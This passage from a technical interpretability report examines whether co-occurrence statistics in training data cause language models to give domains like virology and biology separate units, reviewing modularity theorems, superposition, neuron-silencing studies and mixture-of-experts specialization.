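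3. Count the pages with each combination of domains, separately for crawls before and after the start of 2020 and for each page type.
4. For the virology pages, also count what the other code is: biology, medicine, something else or nothing.

The fourth step is necessary because each page can have at most two codes. A page coded for viruses and medicine may also cover biology, so an analyst should not count it as virology without biology. A page with no second code may also discuss cells at length, since it can do so and still have only one main subject. The query therefore gives a rough upper limit on how many of the pages coded as virology lack biology. Suppose 10,000 pages have a virus code, and of these 5,500 also have a biology code, 3,000 have a medical code and 1,500 have neither. If the codes are correct, at most 45% of these pages lack biology, and the true figure could be close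 to zero.

If the first step finds no pages at 579.2, an analyst can still narrow the search by collecting pages under codes 576, 579, 614 and 616, then labeling their text yes or no for each of the four domains. That collection would miss virus pages filed under politics, travel or education, which are the most likely to lack biology, so the analyst also needs a random sample of pages with other codes.

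## Predicting from co-occurrence whether units will separate

Even with a perfect count of the texts about virology, biology and both, predicting what a network does with them requires a theory of how training turns patterns in data into units and directions. Two recent theories are specific enough to use. One concerns units and depends mainly on whether a combination of domains is missing from the data, while the other concerns directions and depends on how the domains correlate. Their predictions differ for some pairs of domains, and both theories describe networks far simpler than a language model.

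### The range condition

Dorrell and colleagues analyse an autoencoder, a network that encodes its inputs in a layer of units and then reconstructs the inputs from that layer. The inputs are a few numbers called sources, such as an object's position and its size. Each unit's activity is a weighted sum of the sources plus a constant, the bias. With two sources:

activity = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + bias

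The reconstruction is also a weighted sum plus constants, and it must be exact. Activity can't be negative, because the model is based on biological neurons, which can't fire at a negative rate. The best code that meets these conditions is the one with the lowest energy use, defined as the average squared activity plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. A code is modular if every unit is a dedicated unit, meaning that it depends on no more than one source.

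The biases determine whether mixing saves energy. Suppose two uncorrelated sources each range from −1 to 1 and average 0. A unit for either source alone needs a bias of 1 to keep its activity from falling below zero. A unit that adds the two sources needs a bias of 2 if both are ever at −1 together. The other energy terms are equal, so the comparison depends only on the squared biases, which total 1² + 1² = 2 for the separate units and 2² = 4 for the mixed one. If the cases in which both sources are low never occur, so that their sum stays at or above −1.2, the mixed unit needs a bias of only 1.2, whose square is 1.44, and mixing uses less energy. A single case with both sources at −1, however rare, raises the required bias back to 2.

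Theorem 2.1 turns this into an exact test for any dataset. First, shift each source so that its average is zero, and if necessary flip its sign so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. Then choose a weight for each source and add up the weighted sources for every data point. The best code is modular if and only if the following inequality holds for every choice of weights that gives at least two sources some weight:

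(lowest weighted sum)² + Σ w_j w_k cov(s_j, s_k) > Σ (w_j × lowest value of s_j)²

The sum on the left covers every ordered pair of different sources, so it counts each pair twice. The first term is the squared bias that a mixed unit would need, and the right side is the total for separate units. The covariance term appears because a unit that adds two sources uses more energy if they tend to be high together. The penalty on weights, λ, does not appear.

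If the inequality fails for even one choice of weights, the best code mixes sources in at least one unit. Corollary 2.3 gives the simplest case in which it always holds. If the data include every combination of the sources' highest and lowest values, the best code is modular, however strongly the sources are correlated. This condition, called range independence, is sufficient but not necessary, because data that fall slightly short of these combinations can also satisfy the inequality.

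### What happens when corners are missing

Dorrell and colleagues checked the theorem on two datasets that differed by a single point at one corner. The best code was modular when the dataset included that point, but some units mixed the sources when it didn't. Across many other datasets, the inequalities correctly predicted which codes would be modular, while a standard measure of how much the sources depend on each other did not.

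They then trained non-linear networks, which the theorem does not cover. In one task, a network received an image with one bright pixel and had to report which region of the image the pixel was in and where in that region it lay, each as a number from 1 to 9. When region and position were independent, the network gave them separate units. Removing combinations at the corners, such as the lowest region with the lowest position, mixed the units heavily. The units mixed less when region and position were correlated but every corner combination remained, even if the two were as dependent on each other as they were with the corners removed. Removing the combinations along the diagonal did not mix the units. The same pattern appeared in a non-linear autoencoder and in a network that encoded realistic images. The specialization score accounted for the correlation between the sources, so these differences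 are not due only to correlated inputs.

All these networks had constraints that ordinary training lacks. When Dorrell and colleagues removed the constraints in the pixel task, the network did not develop separate units for region and position, even though the two were independent.

Two other experiments are relevant to corners that are rare instead of missing. Both used recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. In one, thinning out the corners of the data made the units less specialized, but more slowly than removing the corners did. In the other, the network had to report its position in a room and its displacement from a reward. In some rooms the reward could be anywhere, and in the rest it was in one of two fixed places. The network used separate units for position and reward unless every room had fixed rewards. A minority of exceptions can apparently be enough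 to keep units separate, at least in a small network with a penalty on activity.

### The condition applied to virology and biology

A domain label is a source with two values, 1 for present and 0 for absent, so the theorem can be worked out for the four counts of texts. Dorrell and colleagues do not do this, so the application below is this report's own.

Let v be the share of texts about virology and b the share about biology, both under half. Because both shares are under half, no signs need flipping, and some texts must be about neither domain. After the shift, the lowest values of the two labels are −v and −b. With weights of 1 or −1, the right side of the inequality is therefore v² + b². The covariance is the share of texts about both domains, minus vb.

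If both weights are 1, the weighted sum is lowest on texts about neither domain, where it is −(v + b). The left side becomes:

(v + b)² + 2(both − vb) = v² + b² + 2 × both

It exceeds the right side by twice the share of texts about both. The other choices of sign work the same way.

| Weight on virology | Weight on biology | Texts with the lowest sum | Left side minus right side |
|---|---|---|---|
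| 1 | 1 | Neither | 2 × both |
| −1 | −1 | Both | (1 − 2v) + (1 − 2b) + 2 × neither |
| 1 | −1 | Biology only | (1 − 2b) + 2 × virology only |
| −1 | 1 | Virology only | (1 − 2v) + 2 × biology only |

Changing the sizes of the weights only multiplies the terms in the last column by positive numbers. If the two domains appear together and each also appears alone, all four differences are positive and the best code is modular, however strong the correlation. Suppose two domains each appear in 20,000 of a million texts, and appear together in 19,900. Their phi is 0.995, but the best code under the theorem still has separate units for them, because each appears in 100 texts without the other.

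If virology never appears without biology, the texts needed for the last row of the table do not exist. The share of texts about both is now v, so the covariance is v − vb. Biology minus virology is 1 on texts about biology but not viruses, and 0 on all others. Its average is b − v, so after the shift its lowest value is −(b − v). The two sides are:

left side = (b − v)² − 2(v − vb) = b² + v² − 2v

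right side = b² + v²

The inequality fails by 2v, twice virology's frequency. It holds for the other three choices of sign, but one failure is enough to make the best code mixed.

Comparing average squared activity leads to the same conclusion. In the earlier invented corpus, virology covers 0.1% of texts and biology 2%. If virology is fully nested in biology, a unit that computes biology minus virology needs no bias, because the result is never negative. Its average squared activity is 0.019, while separate units for the two domains total 0.021. The difference is 0.002, which is twice virology's frequency (2v).

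Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 virology texts contain no biology. Biology minus virology is −1 on those texts, so the unit needs a bias of 1, which makes it active on nearly all the other texts. Its average squared activity rises from 0.019 to about 1.06, far more than that of separate units. A single exception in the million texts would have nearly the same effect.

If the inequality fails, some unit in the best code must mix virology and biology, but virology may still have its own unit. In the proof, Dorrell and colleagues start with a unit for each source and add a third, very weakly active unit that mixes the sources in the proportions that broke the inequality. Virology still has a dedicated unit in that code. Subtracting a little virology from the biology unit would save energy in the same way and leave the virology unit unchanged.

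In either code, the virology unit is inactive on all texts that are not about viruses, so removing it to switch virology off would not affect biology on those texts. But some information about virology would remain, because the mixed unit is less active on virology texts than on other biology texts. Removing the virology unit could therefore still be useful when nesting is complete, although the removal may be partial.

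When two domains never appear in the same text, like virology and computer security in the invented example, the first row of the table is a tie, because a unit that adds the two domains uses exactly as much activity as two separate units. The penalty on weights breaks the tie in favour of separate units, because a shared unit makes the two codes overlap, and overlapping codes need larger weights to decode. The second row also changes, but the inequality still holds if the two domains together cover less than half the texts. In practice, a few pages cover both virology and security, and even one such page removes the tie.

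The table covers only two labels. With four domains there are more inequalities to check, so passing the test for each pair does not prove that all four get separate units. But if even one pair is nested, the four will not all get separate units.

### Constructive interference

The theorem assumes more units than sources, so there are enough units for each source to have its own. Superposition is the opposite case, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

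Prieto and colleagues also use an autoencoder, but theirs compresses its input. Each feature i has a value f_i and a direction w_i in the compressed layer. The network reconstructs the feature as:

reconstruction of i = ReLU(|w_i|² f_i + Σ (w_i · w_j) f_j + bias)

A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term is the feature's own signal, and the sum over all other features is the interference. The dot product w_i · w_j is positive when the two directions point a similar way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they are opposed.

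Elhage and colleagues treated interference mostly as noise. They trained small networks on pairs of features that were always active together. The networks put the two features in a pair at right angles when there were enough dimensions. With fewer dimensions, they placed the two side by side, and in some conditions they merged them into one. Features that were never active together pointed in opposite directions. Opposed features can share one dimension with little added error, because the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it.

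Prieto and colleagues compare weight sizes to explain why a network might use interference between correlated features instead of filtering it out. When a network represents d features in a smaller number of dimensions, m, filtering out interference with a ReLU requires a direction of length about 1 for each feature, so the squared weights add up to about d. If a few broad patterns explain most of the data, the network can instead project the features onto m of those patterns, and the squared weights then add up to m. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 and 200. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, therefore favours the projection.

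The projection reconstructs the data perfectly only if m patterns explain all the variation. Real text has some variation that those patterns don't explain, so the network can use both methods. Related words help reconstruct a word, and the ReLU removes false signals when the word is absent.

Prieto and colleagues tested this on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each of the 1.6 million training samples covered 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in them. With 200 dimensions, the words formed distinct clusters such as sports terms, proper names and verbs. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when they added weight decay. Words also formed clusters with OpenWebText, a second collection of web text.

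In this experiment, the result closest to the question about domains is the cluster of science words in the 200-dimension network, which contained smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The network could only partly restore many of these words, so it had placed them near related words before it could represent them well individually. Placing virology words near other biology words would therefore be weak evidence that a network knows much about virology.

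Rarer words depended most on the other words in the passage. The network reconstructed "Beatles" and the band members' surnames fairly well in real passages, but hardly at all when no other word was present. Other words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the passages that contained it. If virology behaves the same way, a network with limited space will represent it worst in texts that contain no other biology.

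Widening the network weakens this dependence, but the width needed differs between groups. As the network grew, the directions for the names of the months became nearly perpendicular to one another, while those for the rarer Roman numerals still formed an ordered pattern. By analogy, a rare domain such as virology should need a wider network than a common one before its direction becomes independent of its neighbours.

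When each sample covered more text, fewer broad patterns explained most of the variation, so constructive interference became more useful. Co-occurrence measured over whole documents may therefore suggest more sharing of directions than co-occurrence measured over short chunks.

None of this shows whether domains get their own units. The autoencoder's loss and weight penalty depend only on the lengths of the directions and the angles between them, so both stay the same when all the directions are rotated together. Depending on the rotation, a word might line up with a single unit or be spread over all 200, so the theory can't be used to predict which arrangement will occur.

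Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, studied nested concepts such as organism, animal and bird. They observed that words closer together in the hierarchy appear together more often, and proved that, in a simple model of word embeddings, this makes the strongest directions separate broad branches, such as plants from animals, and weaker directions separate finer branches. They found much the same pattern in the vectors that the language model Gemma 2B uses to score possible next words.

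Nava and Wyart also compared narrow concepts with the broader ones above them. In both Gemma and their co-occurrence model, the difference between the two vectors was nearly perpendicular to the broader concept's vector. Virology's vector would then be biology's vector plus a component specific to virology. That component is a plausible target for removing virology while leaving biology in place, but it is a direction and may be spread over many units. Nava and Wyart also left ambiguous words out of the test, and "virus" is ambiguous.

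### Broad distinctions before fine ones

The idea that networks learn a hierarchy from the top down is older. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, solved the equations for a linear network with one hidden layer. The network learns which properties belong to which items, for example that a canary can fly and an oak has bark.

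Their method splits the table of items and properties into independent distinctions, each with a strength called its singular value. Animals against plants is a strong distinction because it explains many entries in the table, while birds against fish explains fewer. If training starts from very small weights, the time to learn a distinction of strength s is:

time = (τ ÷ s) × ln(s ÷ ε)

Here τ depends on the learning rate and ε is the small starting value. A distinction half as strong takes roughly twice as long to learn. Without the hidden layer, the network learns all the distinctions at about the same time.

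By this account, a network should separate biology from unrelated subjects before it separates virology from the rest of biology. It may never learn a very weak distinction, though the threshold for learning can be low. In an example with 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, a category of 40 items with 40 typical properties was strong enough to be learned.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, found the same order of learning in a simplified model of next-word prediction, where the table records which words can follow which contexts. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) reports that relationships of meaning between word vectors appear very early in the training of real language models, including the open model OLMo. This makes a long delay between learning broad and fine distinctions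 less likely, at least for common words.

The order in which a network learns domains does not determine whether they get separate units either. Saxe and colleagues' solution fixes the hidden layer only up to a rotation, so whether a network learns virology early or late, it may or may not have a dedicated unit for it.

### The predictions compared

The table below applies the theories to the thousand invented pages from the first section, in which every virology page also contains biology. The last two columns are extrapolations from words and simple items to whole domains.

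| Pair | Units (range condition) | Directions (superposition) | Order of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested: virology never without biology (phi 0.20) | At least one unit mixes them, but virology may keep its own | Some overlap, especially if space is tight | Biology first, then virology within it |
| Overlapping: chemistry, biology (phi 0.50) | Separate units | Probably more overlap than the nested pair | What they share first, then what distinguishes them |
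| Separate: virology, security (phi −0.01) | Separate units | Little useful overlap, perhaps opposite directions | The broad split between their fields first, each specialty later |

The first prediction about units depends on complete nesting. In the larger invented corpus of a million texts, virology and biology also have a phi of 0.20. But 100 virology texts lack biology, so the range condition predicts separate units for the two domains.

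The two theories disagree most clearly about chemistry and biology. Some texts contain both domains, some only one, and some neither, so the range condition predicts that each domain will have its own units. But the domains are strongly correlated, so their directions should overlap in a compressed network. The predictions differ because the theories assume different numbers of available dimensions. Dorrell and colleagues' network has more units than sources and is penalized for activity, while Prieto and colleagues' network has too few dimensions and keeps its weights smaller by sharing dimensions.

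*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) distinguishes three levels of separation that are useful for stating such predictions. At the strictest level, two functions use different sets of neurons. At the second, they share neurons but occupy subspaces at right angles, which a rotation would reveal. At the third, they occupy distinct subspaces that are not at right angles, which only a more general linear transformation can separate. The range condition concerns the first level. The superposition results concern the angles between subspaces, so strong overlap would count against the second level but still allow the third.

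If the directions for chemistry and biology overlap, that would support Prieto and colleagues' account and suggest that the two domains do not have entirely separate neurons. But distinct directions for virology and biology would not support the range condition.

### From small models to a transformer

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, violates several assumptions of the range condition, the most important of which is exact reconstruction. A language model has to predict the next token, and it needs to represent a text's domain only as far as this improves the prediction.

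Dorrell and colleagues show what can happen when small errors are allowed, using four data points at the corners of a square, one of which made up only 1% of the data. With a heavy penalty for errors, the network reconstructed all four points and the code was modular. With a lighter penalty, it reconstructed the rare point inaccurately and mixed the sources. In the invented corpus, virology without biology makes up 0.01% of texts, a hundredth of that corner's share. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the result depends on the penalty, but a network could easily ignore a corner that rare.

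The exact theorem's prediction changes as soon as one exception exists, because a mixed unit then needs a large bias on every text. A real network could avoid the bias by using a ReLU to cut off negative activity. A unit for biology minus virology would then output 0 instead of −1 on the exceptions, which causes an error on 100 texts and none on the other 999,900. In a trained network, we should therefore expect a gradual rather than sudden change as exceptions become more common.

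Rare texts also contribute little to the training loss. Suppose that giving virology its own unit would lower the loss by 0.1 per token on the texts without biology, and that these texts are of average length. If they make up 0.01% of the corpus, the average loss falls by only 0.00001, which even a small increase in loss on other texts could outweigh. But a corpus of 20 billion documents would contain two million such texts, so the network would have many examples to learn from. How common these texts must be for virology to get its own unit is an open question, and answering it requires estimating the rare cell with the checks described earlier.

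The lack of a penalty on activity is a more basic problem. In a transformer, the activations passed between layers and the outputs of attention heads can be negative. In many current models, even neuron activations can be negative because each is the product of two signals. Without a floor at zero, a unit needs no bias to stay above it, so the argument for separate units does not apply.

Developers commonly use weight decay, but it can't replace a penalty on activity. Dorrell and colleagues prove that, for codes of a given size, the weight penalty is lowest whenever the sources are encoded in directions at right angles, even if individual units respond to several sources. In their model, only the activity penalty makes individual units specialize. Mixture-of-experts layers are somewhat closer to the model, because only a few experts can be active on each token. But this is a fixed limit per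 token rather than a penalty on average energy, so the theorem does not apply directly to experts.

Ordinary training may favour mixed units even when no combination is missing. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) trained ReLU networks by gradient descent to output an object's properties, some of which depended on one of three contexts. Every object appeared in every context, yet the groups of units that produced context-specific properties were each active in two contexts, and other groups corrected the resulting errors. Mixed units emerged because a unit that serves several contexts reduces the error faster. Adding more contexts or hidden layers strengthened the effect. This does not directly test the range condition, since the network had to combine object and context to find the answer, but it shows that range independence does not guarantee dedicated units.

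Applying the theorem also requires identifying the right sources. "Virology" is a label for many pieces of knowledge, such as how a virus enters a cell or which animals carry influenza. A network might give some of them separate units and represent the rest in units it shares with biology. Dorrell and colleagues extend the range condition to sources with several dimensions, but this extension doesn't show that a domain label is such a source.

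What counts as a data point is also unclear. In the theorem, it is one state of the network. The nearest equivalent in a transformer is a single token with its context, which is another reason to count the four cells over short chunks of text.

Constructive interference carries over somewhat better. Prieto and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to track which words had appeared so far in a passage, and related words again formed clusters. But that task rewards the network for storing co-occurring words, so it is much closer to their autoencoder's task than to next-token prediction. Nava and Wyart found the geometry they predicted in a real language model, but note that their theory does not yet explain how a transformer acquires it.

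A controlled training experiment could tell the two main theories apart. One model would train on the invented corpus as it is, and another on the same corpus without the 100 virology texts that lack biology. Removing those texts would raise phi only from 0.20 to 0.21, so the superposition account predicts almost no change in the directions. If the range condition applies to rare texts in a transformer, more units should mix virology with biology in the second model. A third model, trained without 100 of the virology texts that contain biology, would show how much of any change comes from having less virology to learn from.

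## Checking for dedicated units in a trained network

An experiment like this needs a reliable way to tell whether a unit mixes virology with biology. This is difficult with ordinary text because the two domains usually appear together, so a unit used for only one of them is also active on most texts about the other.

Suppose a unit has an activity of 1 on every biology text in the invented corpus of a million texts and 0 on everything else. Since 900 of the 1,000 virology texts also cover biology, the unit's average activity is 0.9 on virology texts and only 0.02 on the rest. A researcher who compared only these two averages would call it a virology unit, although its activity depends only on whether a text covers biology.

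### Correcting for correlated domains

Dorrell and colleagues designed a measure that corrects for this, called conditional information-theoretic modularity (CInfoM). It is based on how much a unit's activity helps to predict one domain for someone who already knows every other label of the text. For domain i, this is a difference between two amounts of mutual information, I:

conditional information = I(activity; all labels) − I(activity; all labels except i)

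Dividing the result by the uncertainty about domain i that the other labels leave gives a value from 0 to 1. A unit's specialization is its largest value divided by the sum of its values for all domains. With d domains, the score for a whole network is:

CInfoM = (average specialization − 1/d) ÷ (1 − 1/d)

The score is 1 if each unit is informative about only one domain, and 0 if each is equally informative about all of them.

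The correction raises the score of the biology unit above from 0.42 to 1. The unit's activity removes all the uncertainty about biology and, because the domains are correlated, 41% of the uncertainty about virology. Without conditioning, its specialization is 1 ÷ 1.41, or 0.71, which gives the score of 0.42. But someone who already knows the biology label learns nothing more about virology from this unit, so its conditional value for virology is 0 and its score is 1.

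A single score for a whole network is still a poor guide to whether virology has dedicated units. If 50 units out of 10,000 are informative only about viruses and the rest are equally informative about both domains, the score is 0.005, even though those 50 might be enough for a switch. The score can also be too high, because the ratio ignores how much information a unit carries. A unit that is barely informative about anything counts as fully specialized if the little information it carries concerns only one domain. Listing the conditional values for each unit is safer.

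### The unnoticed third variable

CInfoM corrects only for domains that have labels. Dorrell and colleagues showed the problem with a recurrent network that had to track three objects as it moved through a room. The objects lay at random in half the rooms and clustered along a line in the other half, so their positions were correlated, but every combination could occur. Each unit encoded one object, as the range theorem predicts. But when the analysis left out one of the objects, the units that encoded it seemed to mix the other two.

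A unit dedicated to medicine could easily look like a mixture of virology and biology, because it would be active on pages about antiviral drugs and on pages about diseased cells. If nobody has labelled medicine as a domain, the researcher may conclude that the network has merged virology and biology when it keeps them apart.

The format of the test can mislead in the same way. Zhou and colleagues compared the most important neurons for multiple-choice questions with those for free-form text on the same kind of content. The two sets overlapped by 35% on average, while sets from two samples in the same format overlapped by 61% or 67%, depending on the format. If the virology test consists of exam questions and the biology test of web pages, much of the difference between the two sets of neurons may come from the format.

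The labels should therefore include medicine and format as well as the four domains. Reading the texts that most activate an apparently mixed unit may also reveal a subject that nobody thought to label.

### Test texts for every cell

Choosing the test texts well removes much of the problem before any statistical analysis. If equally many texts are about both virology and biology, only virology, only biology, and neither, the two labels are uncorrelated. The biology unit then has an average activity of 0.5 on both virology texts and other texts, so it no longer looks like a virology unit.

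Filling every cell also separates units that natural text may not. The table gives the activity of four imaginary units.

| The unit responds to | Neither | Biology only | Virology only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Virology | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The sum of the two | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Viruses, but only alongside biology | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Without texts that are only about virology, the second and fourth units behave identically, and no statistic, including CInfoM, can tell them apart. These texts matter because virology usually co-occurs with other domains, which also makes them hard to find, but a large corpus should contain enough of them. At a rate of 100 per million, a sample of ten million texts would contain about 1,000 of them.

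Four domains have sixteen combinations, so 50 texts for each would make a test set of 800. Some combinations, such as virology and computer security without biology or chemistry, may be too rare to find by searching. A person can write the missing texts, or edit existing ones by cutting the sentences about a domain. The network may react to an edited text partly because it reads oddly, so researchers should report results on written or edited texts separately from results on found texts. All the texts should have similar lengths and formats.

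If a combination of domains never occurred in training, texts that contain it measure how the network generalizes. They are still useful, because a unit that responds to viruses in a text with no biology is better evidence of a virology unit than anything the network does on ordinary pages.

### Feature clusters in Gemma-2-2b

Li and colleagues found that features in Gemma-2-2b that are active together tend to have similar directions. This is the clearest evidence that co-occurrence affects a real language model. The match was closest when they measured co-occurrence with the phi coefficient. To check that it was not due to chance, they trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's co-occurrence group from its direction.

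The classifier did 74 standard deviations better with the real directions than with random ones. In a second test, groups based on co-occurrence agreed with groups based on direction 954 standard deviations more than expected by chance. With thousands of features, these figures establish that the effect exists but not how large it is. Features with similar directions also had higher phi, but this relationship was weaker in the model's first layer than in the middle.

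The groups are very broad. When Li and colleagues asked for two groups, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue and another mainly for long scientific papers. This split partly reflects format. Virology, biology and chemistry would probably fall mostly into the group for papers, so the result can't show how the model arranges them relative to one another.

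Li and colleagues call these groups of features "lobes", by analogy with the brain. The analogy is misleading for anyone who hopes to switch a domain off, because a surgeon can remove a brain lobe from one place, whereas a group of features is only a set of similar directions. A rotation could spread those directions over many units while keeping them just as similar to each other.

Closeness also makes it harder to remove one direction without removing part of another. Suppose the directions for virology and biology have a cosine of 0.5, where 0 would mean a right angle and 1 the same direction. Deleting everything along the virology direction then removes a quarter of the biology signal, measured by its squared length. Li and colleagues say they have not explained why the groups form. One possible explanation is the useful interference that Prieto and colleagues found between related words.

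### Features that an autoencoder may miss

An autoencoder may find one feature for viruses and cells together even when the model represents them separately. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) studies when an autoencoder can recover the features that produced a set of activations. Its theory guarantees that the true features can be identified only if, for every pair of features, the share of one feature's data points that also contain the other is well below 1/√n, where n is the number of features.

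In a test of this limit on artificial data with 256 features in 48 dimensions, the proportion of features that the autoencoder recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√n, which is 1/16 (about 6%) for 256 features.

This is the same one-sided share that distinguishes nested domains from overlapping ones, and it is 90% for virology in the invented corpus. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the theory counts features at single tokens and real features are much narrower than a domain. The proof of recovery also applies only to a simplified version of one training method. Autoencoders trained on real models separate some related subjects, as Anthropic's immunology feature shows. Still, an autoencoder is most likely to fail on nested subjects, so a missing virology feature is weak evidence about the model.

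### Silencing neurons

Silencing neurons directly tests whether a network has dedicated units. Armstrong and colleagues did this for school subjects and found little selectivity. Silencing a subject's neurons did at most 2.4 times as much damage to that subject as to the others. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found much stronger separation, but between kinds of thinking. They tested six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks covering language and formal, physical and social reasoning.

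For each task, Han and colleagues wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored each neuron by multiplying the change in its activity between the two versions by its estimated influence on the choice between the two answers. They counted the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores as the task's neurons. To silence these neurons, they replaced each one's activity with its value from the other version of the problem, then measured accuracy on every other task.

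| Neurons silenced | Fall in accuracy on tasks of the same kind | Fall on other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Across all pairs of tasks, accuracy fell by 25.9% when the two tasks were of the same kind and by 2.5% when they were of different kinds. The method probably explains part of the contrast with school subjects. The two versions of a problem share almost all their subject matter, so a neuron that responds only to the subject is about equally active in both and gets a low score. This leaves the neurons that help work out the answer.

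Results from GPT-2, an older model, support this reading. GPT-2 represents the meanings of physical and social words, but it could not solve the reasoning tasks. Its neurons for language were separate from the rest, but the three kinds of reasoning did not have separate neurons. Dedicated neurons seem to depend more on what a model can do with a text than on what the text is about. Questions on virology and general biology need much the same kind of reasoning, so these results give no reason to expect separate neurons for them.

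In the theory of Dorrell and colleagues, units specialize because activity is penalized. The models that Han and colleagues studied developed specialized units without any such penalty, so dedicated neurons must be able to arise in at least one other way.

Experiments on a single subject are harder to interpret. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) ranked neurons by their average activity and silenced the most active ones. Silencing the top 1% reduced performance on medicine by 20%, and silencing the top 5% reduced it by 62.6%. These drops could mean that a small set of neurons is specific to medicine, or that the most active neurons are ones every subject needs. Distinguishing these explanations would require running the same test on law or history and also silencing random sets of neurons of the same size.

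The result also depends on how many neurons are silenced. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for neurons tied to one type of fact, such as where people were born. Silencing them hardly affected other types of fact until the number silenced passed a certain point, after which those deteriorated too. For most types, silencing 3,000 neurons together also did damage that silencing only the last 2,000 did not. A test may therefore show no effect on a domain if it silences too few neurons, or make the domain's units look shared if it silences too many. A test for virology units should try several numbers of neurons and report the damage to biology at each.

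### Whether experts specialize by subject

Mixture-of-experts models have larger units, called experts, that look easier to switch off, but researchers disagree about what they do. Ordinary experts mostly specialize in types of word or narrow tasks, as earlier sections described. Herbst and colleagues found that single neurons inside experts respond to fewer things than neurons in models without experts, especially when the router uses a smaller share of the experts. These findings show specialization, but not necessarily by subject.

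In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) attribute the apparent specialization of experts to how the router works. The router multiplies a token's activations by a fixed table of weights to score each expert, then picks the experts with the highest scores. Two tokens with similar activations must therefore get similar scores, and the researchers found this in all five models they examined. In their view, routing adds no specialization beyond the differences already present in the model's activations.

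Their account links directions to units in a way that the theories in the previous section do not. If co-occurrence brings the directions for virology and biology closer together, the router will tend to send tokens from both domains to the same experts. But distant directions don't guarantee separate experts, because Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also found that tokens with quite different activations can get similar scores.

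They also give reasons to distrust patterns that look meaningful. When different models answered the same mathematics question, their use of experts overlapped by about 60%, no more than for entirely different questions. In deep layers, a model sometimes used nearly the same experts to read prompts from unrelated domains. Experts that were idle during reading still mattered once the model began to write. A test that records expert use only on prompts could therefore miss experts that the model needs for a domain.

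Wang, Xu and colleagues raise a related objection in *The Illusion of Specialization*. In three models, they found a small "standing committee" of experts that received most of the routing whatever the subject of the exam question. Switching off a committee member would presumably harm every subject. The evidence for language-specific experts is stronger. The paper cites early multilingual studies that reported them, which fits Armstrong and colleagues' finding that languages are strongly separated among neurons.

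In *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that in models that handle both images and text, text tokens group by part of speech more than by domain, while pieces of images group by domain. They also identified the words that best match each expert's routing weights, and called an expert medical if at least nine of its top ten words were medical. One layer of the model Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B had 23 such experts, and medical inputs used them more than other inputs did.

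Text and images probably differ because most words in a medical sentence, such as "the" and "with", are equally common in other subjects, whereas almost every part of a tissue scan is medical. Marsili and colleagues also retrained only the experts for a chosen domain and matched the results of retraining the whole model. This suggests that retraining those experts is a useful way to add medical skill, but it doesn't show that the model can handle other subjects without them.

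The meaningful unit could also be a path, the sequence of experts that a token passes through, layer by layer. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* reports that single experts serve many meanings, while paths are much more specific. A colon takes one path when it introduces a list and another when it separates hours from minutes. If subjects also have their own paths, switching off one subject's path would be difficult because each expert on it is also on many other paths.

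Zhou and colleagues offer the best reply to the sceptics, though their results show only that experts can lean towards one domain while still serving several. They looked at neurons that were among the most important for only one of their nine groups of text. On average, 13 to 23% of experts had a disproportionate share of a given group's neurons, and together held 66 to 83% of them. On new text, the share of tokens that the router sent to those experts was 4 to 26 percentage points higher for their own group than for other groups.

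This preference falls far short of dedication, since only 28 to 40% of a group's most important neurons were exclusive to it. That figure somewhat overstates the sharing between subjects, because most subjects appear in two groups, one for each format. But the subjects tested (medicine, mathematics, code, Chinese and chat) were also much further apart than virology and biology, and more closely related subjects would presumably share more neurons.

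### The same text under another training rule

The dispute so far concerns models trained in the usual way. Wang and colleagues, who built EMO, changed the training. They trained two models of the same design on the same trillion tokens. Each model has 14 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active on any token.

In EMO, all the tokens in a document share a pool of experts. The router averages each expert's scores over the whole document and keeps the highest-ranked experts. The pool's size varies randomly between documents so that the model learns to work with pools of any size. Unlike training that uses labels to assign domains to units, this rule gets information about subjects only from document boundaries.

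To compare how the models use experts across subjects, Wang and colleagues ran 20 million documents with WebOrganizer topic labels through both models. They averaged the router's preferences for each topic and calculated the cosine similarity between those averages. They also tested the models on exam questions after keeping only the experts most relevant to each subject.

| | Ordinary training | Document pools |
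|---|---|---|
| Similarity of expert use, most pairs of topics | Above 0.6 | Below 0.4 |
| Loss when keeping 25% of experts | About 10 points | About 1 point |
| Loss when keeping 12.5% of experts | About 15 points | About 3 points |
| Full model on the MMLU exam | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| Full model on school mathematics | 13.9 | 12.0 |

The separation was clearest in the later layers and had little effect on the full model's performance, although it did slightly worse on several tests. When few experts remained, the ordinary model performed poorly even with a better method of choosing them. Its knowledge of a subject seems to be spread over most of its experts, so no small subset would contain all of it.

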